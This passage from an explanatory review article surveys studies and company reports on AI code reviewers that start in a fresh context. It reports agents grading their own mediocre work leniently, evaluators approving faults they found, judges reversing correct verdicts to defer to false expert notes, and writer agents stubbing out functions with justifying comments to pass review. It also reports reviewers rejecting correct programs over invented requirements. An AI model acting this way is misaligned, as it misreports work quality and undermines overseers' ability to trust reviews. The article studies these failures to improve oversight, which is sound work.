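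It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was accepted, but only 64.2% of those discovered later. So fresh reviewers did worse on the bugs where a second check would have helped most. Scores also dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large company codebases, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines.

When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file. Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of their reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They ran code in only about 8% of their turns, though running it sometimes revealed bugs that reading did not. For example, Claude Opus 5 once built a small test to prove that a file was missing from the finished program.

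Merging reviews from different models helped no more than merging several reviews from the same model. In its top five comments, GPT-5.6 Sol identified an average of 57.3% of the known bugs. Merging three of its reviews raised this to 60.8%, while merging reviews from three different models gave 59.8%. Asking for a more comprehensive list in a single review gave about 62.7%, at less than a third of the cost of either merging method. The benchmark counts only known bugs, though, so these figures don't measure how many of the extra comments were false alarms.

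Many of the changes date from before coding agents existed, so the models were probably reviewing someone else's work in most cases. These reviews show that a reviewer can miss a great deal even when it has no earlier decisions to defend and doesn't share the writer's training.

### Preferring one's own answer

A new session probably has the same preferences as the old one, so a model acting as a judge may still favour its own writing style. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) tested for this self-preference on summaries. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) explains that such early tests did not separate bias from real differences in quality.

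*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that strong models favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were better. But strong models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer when it was wrong, particularly on competition maths and a broad multiple-choice exam.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a model and its rival disagree on 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. If the model is right on 80 and always chooses its own answer, it judges 80% of the questions correctly but misses all 20 of its own errors, which are what a reviewer is needed to catch.

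The model can make these mistakes without recognising its own style. If it wrongly believes that `weekday()` returns 6 for a Saturday, it will prefer a date function with `>= 6` to one with `>= 5`, whoever wrote them. Khullar and colleagues saw little favouritism when models rated patches in a new context with no sign of who wrote them. Rating one patch is a different task from choosing between two answers, so an agent that picks the best of several drafts may have a bigger problem than one that reviews a single draft. If tests that run the code are available, they are a better way to choose between drafts.

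### Rejecting correct programs

Fresh reviewers also report faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each requirement came with one program labelled correct and one labelled faulty. Some prompts asked only for a yes or no, while the fullest also asked the model to explain any "no" and write a corrected program.

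The models wrongly rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. On HumanEval, a common set of programming exercises, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 73.2% under the fullest prompt. Jin and Chen classified the reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections. In almost half, the model claimed that the logic was faulty, often without an example that would expose the fault. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that nobody had stated, such as objecting that a function for counting weekdays ignores public holidays. Mistaken claims about boundaries, such as whether the count should include the end date, accounted for 13%, and misreadings of the requirements for 12%.

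Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found that many of the supposed false alarms were correct. One of the three sets of exercises had tests that never ran their own checks, so any program that loaded had passed. Farrag first removed programs that better tests showed were mislabeled, then looked for real defects in the "correct" programs that reviewers had rejected. These checks brought the number of newly exposed faulty programs to 79. The table gives the share of supposedly correct programs that the models rejected.

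| Study and labels | Verdict only | Explanation and fix too |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, labels checked with better tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, labels corrected after further checks | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The drop between the first two rows reflects newer models and other changes in the set-up. Most of the remaining drop comes from correcting the labels, although the last two rows also include Java programs. The final figures may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs and could have missed defects in those every reviewer accepted.

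In one round of checks, Farrag confirmed 39 new defects, and in 29 of these cases a reviewer that rejected the program had named the actual defect. Any study that counts false alarms against a fixed list of known faults can mistake real defects for false alarms, and Song's precision figures share this weakness.

Better reviewers also raise fewer false alarms. With the fullest prompt and programs labeled by the better tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of the correct programs, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. But using another company's model as the reviewer can add new false alarms. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 9.4% of the false alarms from GPT and Gemini reviewers to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. Most of these were claims that a tool or feature in the work didn't exist.

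### When a warning is worth acting on

Even a low rate of false rejection can make warnings unreliable if most of the work is sound, so the same reviewer's warnings become less trustworthy as the writer improves. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, a reviewer with Farrag's final rates for the fullest prompt would reject about 9.9 of the faulty programs and 5.3 of the 90 correct ones (5.9%). About 35% of its rejections would be false alarms, compared with 12% if 30 of the programs were faulty.

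Acting on a false alarm can do harm. When Farrag's reviewers rejected a program that was faulty, 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed the tests, but when they rejected one that still counted as correct after all the checks, 28.9% of their fixes failed the tests or didn't run. Explanations and fixes are therefore useful to a developer who can check them, but an agent that applies every fix automatically will break some working code.

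Repeating a review removes few of the false alarms. Farrag's set-up accidentally requested some reviews twice, and only 28 of 167 rejections of programs labelled correct became acceptances the second time. Some of the rejected programs may have been faulty despite their label. Even so, requiring two fresh reviews to agree before accepting a finding would let most of these rejections through.

Being able to run code did not stop one agent from rejecting correct programs. Farrag gave OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, 143 correct and 157 faulty programs, with permission to run code. It accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 26 of the correct ones (18.2%). The six models without tools had rejected an average of 8.8% of the same correct programs. The tools may not explain this difference, because the agent also used a different model, and one of the six, a smaller OpenAI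 model, had rejected 16.8% without running anything. Some of the 26 rejections may also have been justified, because this test used labels from before the last round of corrections.

The agent's records show that it used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. A correct count from its rewritten date function doesn't show that the original was wrong. It would be better to instruct the agent to find an input on which the submitted program gives the wrong result, and to run the unmodified program on it before proposing any change; a single Saturday would be enough to test `>= 6`.

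When Farrag gave the six models ready-made test results, showing what each program returned for the examples in its requirement, false rejections fell by only 1.5 points. With the final labels, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Examples in a requirement usually cover ordinary cases, while reviewers tend to object to unusual ones.

### Verdicts passed on in a handover

A review request can include an earlier verdict on the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how a false verdict affects the review. They gave four models the complete record of an agent's work on a task and tools to inspect the result, then asked whether the agent had succeeded. Each model judged each task three times, and the majority answer counted.

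The researchers then added a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the model's. This note was false whenever the model's original verdict was correct. The table gives each model's accuracy without the note, its accuracy if a false note accompanied every correct verdict, and the share of correct verdicts that the false note overturned.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy with false notes | Right verdicts overturned |
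|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 11% |

The judge that was most accurate without a note became the least accurate when given one, even though all four judges could inspect the finished work. In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and met the requirements, but failed the agent and wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

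Brown and colleagues had a panel of models compare the reviews with and without the note. According to the panel, in 75% of the verdicts that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly reversed, and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, the model investigated properly and reached the right conclusion but then sided with the expert. The two smaller models more often stopped investigating too soon or invented a reason to agree. Telling a strong reviewer to look harder is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Both Claude models gave in slightly more often in the reviews where they investigated longest, although harder tasks could account for that.

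### Which notes do the most damage

The source and wording of a note matter. In a separate test by Brown and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to say which errors from a fixed list appeared in a failed piece of work. When it left an error unmarked and then read a note saying the error was present, it marked the error 80% of the time if the note came from a human expert and 38% of the time if it came from another AI judge. An agent may therefore find a message from another agent less persuasive than one from a person, but the message still has a large effect.

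Both kinds of note led the judge to mark more errors, but notes that claimed an error was present had roughly two to three times the effect of notes that asked the judge to check for it. Asking a reviewer to "check how the function treats Saturdays" is therefore safer than saying "the function treats Saturdays incorrectly".

A note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work also overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts across the judges and task sets. An agent that starts a review with "I think this is done" might have a similar effect, although this test covered only notes that contradicted the judge.

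On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. On the other set, which required agents to fix bugs in real software, a false claim of success turned 36% of correct rejections into approvals, while a false claim of failure overturned 21% of correct approvals. This is worrying for code review, because the session that wrote the code is more likely to report success than failure.

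A claim in the instructions or in a final user message also had about twice the effect of the same claim in the middle of the agent's record. So a reviewer might be influenced less by a claim in the writer's record than by the same claim in its task message.

### Warning the reviewer

The best remedy that Brown and colleagues tried was a one-line warning telling the judge that any earlier verdict might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the warning cut the share of right verdicts that a false note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a true note corrected from 30% to 12%.

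Suppose a judge is right on 75 of 100 tasks and every note contradicts it. Without the warning, the notes turn about 13.5 right verdicts wrong and correct 7.5 wrong ones, a net loss of 6. With the warning, they turn 3.75 wrong and correct 3, a net loss of less than 1. The warning helps here because most of the notes are false. If a team's notes are usually right when they disagree with the reviewer, the warning could make its reviews worse. The researchers also wrote the warning knowing exactly what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well on subtler claims.

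Leaving earlier verdicts out of the request avoids this trade-off, but the reviewer still sees claims that are part of the work itself. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a condition didn't do what was claimed in both a code comment and the description of the change, yet every model they tested approved it. In another task, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

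A comment reading "skip weekends" above `weekday() >= 6`, which matches only Sundays, could mislead a fresh reviewer in the same way. Deleting comments before a review would prevent that, but the comment may be the only sign that the function was supposed to skip Saturdays too.

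## Reports from deployed coding agents

Several companies run fresh-context reviewers on real code every day, and some have published figures. Their reports are useful for learning what a reviewer costs, how often developers act on its comments and what it finds. They can't isolate the effect of a fresh context, because none compares a fresh reviewer with the writer's own session on the same changes, with the same instructions and tools. Some of the companies also sell the reviewers they describe.

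The usual measure is how often a comment leads to a change in the code. This is only a rough guide to whether the comment was right, since a developer may change a harmless line to satisfy the reviewer or put off fixing a real bug. It also leaves out every bug the reviewer missed.

### A builder and a separate evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, an engineer's account of getting Claude to build whole applications without help. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether a layout is good.

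The engineer handed the grading to a separate agent, but this alone did not end the leniency. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, reasoned that they didn't matter, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer's explanation is that a language model tends to judge any language model's output generously. If so, a new session removes only part of the leniency.

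The engineer did find it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work, but gives no figures for either attempt. To correct the evaluator's leniency, the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times until the grading was reasonable. Separation may have helped more by giving each job its own instructions than by withholding the builder's history from the evaluator. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, agents in their original sessions also improved after receiving a message that their work was incomplete.

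The engineer compared the full system with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but its games didn't respond to the player. The full system produced a game that worked, with some flaws. But this was one run of each, and the full system differed in much more than its evaluator's context. A third agent had expanded the one-sentence request into a plan with 16 features. The evaluator had its own instructions and a tool for clicking through the running program, which it used to find bugs such as a fill tool that placed tiles only at the two ends of a drag. The single agent would presumably have noticed that nothing moved if it had tried to play its own game.

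The evaluator also had some prior knowledge of the work, because it negotiated with the builder before each stage over what "done" would mean and how to test it. This kept the review close to the requirements, but the evaluator had already approved the plan when it judged the result.

### The same model as writer and reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent. The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.

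Bias toward its own model's code wouldn't obviously produce the seven-point gap. A lenient reviewer would probably raise fewer doubts and might comment only on the most obvious faults, which developers would be more likely to fix. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the share of human-written pull requests that received comments, so we can't tell whether the reviewer commented less often on Codex's code. People may also respond differently to comments on code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests may differ.

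A more controlled test used faults in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, and varied how much computation the reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the writer had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious faults. But it found fewer of the known faults in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its recall on Codex-written code fell faster as the available computation decreased.

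Shared blind spots could explain this result, but so could a difference in how hard the bugs were to find, since Codex may have removed its easier bugs before submitting the code. The test can't separate the two explanations because no reviewer with different training checked the same code. It probably also overstates recall on both kinds of code, because it leaves out any fault the earlier reviewer missed.

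### Repository access

The main practical question in using a fresh reviewer is what information to give it in place of the writer's history. Most earlier code reviewers received only the changed lines and perhaps some of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the reviewer can't see how the change affects the rest of the project.

OpenAI had people judge reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important faults but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms, whereas changing a reviewer's instructions usually improves one of these and worsens the other. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

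Some of what a reviewer needs isn't in the repository. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, studied Kleene, a review system at the Japanese company GA technologies. They call its reviews "self-review" because the developer who made the change requests them, but the reviewers are subagents that start without the conversation history, so the reviews are fresh-context. One subagent uses rules that Kleene extracts from human reviewers' comments on earlier changes.

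To decide which human review comments were worth turning into rules, Kleene gave a fresh model the project as it stood before each comment and asked it to review the change. In 627 of 974 cases (64%), the model didn't make the human's point in up to three attempts. The cases weren't a random sample, because earlier steps had selected comments that seemed valuable and applicable to other code. Another model judged whether two comments matched.

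Asada and colleagues then tested how much the missing knowledge helps. They took five rules and created 20 code changes. Ten had a problem the reviewer should report, and the other ten were cases where it should not ask for a particular change. Claude Opus 5 reviewed every change with no extra knowledge, with the original human comments, and with the extracted rule.

| Extra knowledge | Problems reported, out of 10 | Unwanted changes demanded where the rule didn't apply, out of 5 | Unwanted changes demanded where an exception applied, out of 5 |
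|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Original human comments | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Extracted rule | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the human comments raised the number of problems reported from three to eight. With only five rules, the uncertainty is large (the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 10 to 90 percentage points). The comments may also have a drawback (last column). The rules included their exceptions, but when the reviewer had only the old comments, it demanded the unwanted change in four of the five cases where an exception applied. Someone who gives a reviewer a rule should also state its exceptions. The researchers built the cases with the rules in view, which may have favoured the rules.

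Irrelevant information can also hinder a review. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing code within its whole project, includes a case where a search tool fetched the wrong context for a change to payment software, and Claude could not judge the issue properly. An agent that explores the project itself can at least keep looking if the first file doesn't help.

### Reviewers that see only the changes

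Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives its code reviewer very little context. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that the reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request written by Devin, about 58% of them severe. A separate review evidently catches bugs that Devin leaves in the code when it finishes. Yan doesn't report how many bugs Devin would have found if asked to review the code in the same session, or how many of the reported bugs were false alarms.

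Yan attributes the benefit of fresh-context review mainly to the shorter context, because a session that has run for hours is more likely to overlook important details. Yan doesn't attribute it to agents defending their own work, since they "don't have egos". The reviewer also has to work out what the code is for without the specification, so it is free to question the user's instructions, such as a request for something insecure. That might help with security, but it would do little for the date function, whose only fault is that it breaks a requirement.

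At Cognition, the reviewer's findings go back to the coding agent, which filters them using what it knows about the user's instructions and its own decisions. Without this step, the agents can loop endlessly, disobey the user or do work that nobody asked for. Cognition gives reviewers a fresh context, but when a weaker model asks a stronger one for advice during a task, it passes along a copy of the full context, because an adviser with only part of it may be poorly informed. The best amount of context seems to depend on whether the second model is looking for faults or helping to decide what to do next.

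Jarred Sumner's July 2026 account of rewriting Bun, a program for running JavaScript, describes fresh-context review on a much larger scale. Up to 64 Claude sessions at a time translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, and at least two other sessions checked each piece of work. Sumner separated the roles because "The Claude that wrote the code wants the code to get accepted", as a human author might. This is an argument for reviewing in a clean context, but Sumner didn't test it by having the writers review their own work.

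Each reviewer in the Bun project got the changed lines without the writer's reasoning and was told to find out how the code was wrong. The reviewers caught real bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible. In one case, the program freed memory that another library was still using and would later have freed again.

The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, despite the reviews and a test suite with more than a million checks. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside an assertion. Zig always runs such a step, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that is removed from release builds, so the released program skipped it. Two reviewers with no attachment to the code had missed this error. It resembles the confusion between `weekday()` and `isoweekday()`, where a line looks right to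 any session that doesn't account for the difference.

One episode suggests that the reviewers' instructions also mattered. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some writers replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins and added long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. The justifications were in the code the reviewers received, and a fresh context alone had not been enough to make the reviewers reject them.

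### Reviews by the same product and by others

If models favoured their own code in practice, public code reviews might show it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) covers 248,641 pull requests, each written by one AI agent and reviewed by at least one. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review. The table gives the average number of comments per pull request for the four reviewers with enough pull requests of each kind.

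| Reviewer | Written by other products | Written by the same product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | +58% |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | −2% |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | +65% |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | +64% |

Three of the four reviewers left more comments on their own product's work, the opposite of what simple favouritism would produce. But the averages exaggerate the difference, because most of it comes from a small number of pull requests with many comments. When Copilot is the reviewer, a random pull request from its own product is only 15 percentage points more likely to have more comments than a random one from the other group than it is to have fewer. Copilot accounts for 80% of same-product reviews, so the overall total mostly reflects that one product.

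Comment counts are a poor measure of leniency. A reviewer might leave six remarks about variable names and miss the Saturday bug, or leave a single comment that identifies it. The pull requests also weren't matched for size, programming language or project, and a large change gives a reviewer more to comment on. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that the mix of comments from one independent reviewer, CodeRabbit, varied with the product that wrote the code. It classed 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's work as suggestions for restructuring, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. CodeRabbit was the reviewer each time, so this could reflect different kinds of code.

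One product may use several models, and two products may run on the same model, so some cross-product reviews could be a model reviewing its own work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a controlled test in which known models review equivalent pull requests that contain known faults and don't show who wrote them.

### What developers do with the comments

In these reports, developers act on roughly a fifth to a half of review comments, depending on the system and on what its owners count. The lowest figure comes from Kleene. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), which analyzes about 31,000 CodeRabbit reviews, gives a figure in the middle of the range.

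| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex comments followed by a change | 52.7% |
| *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | CodeRabbit reviews that developers accepted | 36.4% |
| Asada and colleagues | Kleene's rule-based comments recorded as fixed | 21.5% |

The differences between these systems aren't enough to rank them. Developers didn't reject all of the remaining 63.6% of CodeRabbit's reviews, since some started a discussion. Kleene reviews code before anyone else sees it, and a comment stays undecided if the developer ends the session early.

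Kleene's reviewers produced 13,287 comments over 65 days. Developers received 7,697 of them, and Kleene's records also include the rest. Before reporting an issue, each reviewer had to check whether it could cause a failure or future trouble, whether it would affect other people's code, and whether the grounds for raising it would persuade the developer. The rule-based reviewer put forward 885 comments, of which 190 were recorded as fixed. Developers made the decision in 139 of those cases, and the other 51 came from a mode in which Kleene applies repairs itself. Asada and colleagues warn that "fixed" records a change to the code and doesn't prove that the comment was correct.

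OpenAI also chose to report fewer, better findings, on the grounds that people stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a finding as

*P*(correct) × saving − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A finding with a 60% chance of being right then saves the developer an average of 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes, while one with a 30% chance loses 6 minutes. A correct remark about a typo may also be worth less than the time it takes to read. This is a reason to ask the reviewer for serious faults rather than every possible problem.

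In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic similarly recommends telling the reviewer to flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. It warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that fixing them all leads to needless layers of code and tests for situations that can't occur.

That warning seems at odds with Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of a product that sends a team of agents to review each pull request. Engineers at Anthropic marked fewer than 1% of the product's findings as incorrect. The agents check one another's findings before reporting them, which may remove many false alarms. But the figure doesn't include any bad findings that engineers ignored without marking, and a correct finding may describe a problem that isn't worth fixing. Controlled tests have found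 much higher rates of false alarms, even with recent models.

The product raised the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantial comments from 16% to 54%. It reported issues on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50. One of the small pull requests it flagged changed a single line and would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem. Output per engineer had tripled over the previous year, so many pull requests were getting only a quick look, and the alternative to the product was often hardly any review.

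A busy team may also come to rely on the reviewer too much. Trębacz and colleagues call this a serious risk because people could start treating a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. OpenAI has seen fewer accepted changes that later needed bug fixes. This is encouraging, but Trębacz and colleagues give no numbers, and other things may have changed over the same period.

### The cost of a separate reviewer

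Deeper reviews cost much more. A review by Anthropic's team of agents takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25 per pull request. On the contest problems in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, having GPT-5.5 review its own drafts in a new session added about $0.12 per problem, or roughly $0.95 for each extra program that passed, after subtracting the ones it broke. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed those drafts instead, each extra pass cost about $1.40. Claude added six more passes than GPT-5.5 did, and those six cost around $2.50 each. Neither reviewer produced a net gain on Claude's drafts.

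Fixing the problems a review finds can cost more than the review itself. Anthropic's engineer ran a later version of the builder and evaluator on a request for a music production program and published the cost of each stage.

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| Three evaluations | 25 minutes | $10.39 |
| Two rounds of further building | 1 hour 13 minutes | $42.77 |

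The evaluations made up about 8% of the $124.70 total cost, but the work that followed them made up another 34%. In the video game comparison, the full system cost $200 and took six hours, while the single agent cost $9 and took 20 minutes. The full system also attempted a much larger program, so the evaluations can't account for most of the difference in cost.

Whether the evaluator is worth the expense depends on how hard the task is for the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the applications were near the limit of what the builder could do alone, and the evaluator caught important problems throughout. With Opus 4.6, the builder could handle many of the same tasks reliably, so the evaluator was unnecessary for those. The music program was still hard enough for the evaluator to help. Its first review found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and its second found a recording button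 that switched on and off without recording anything.
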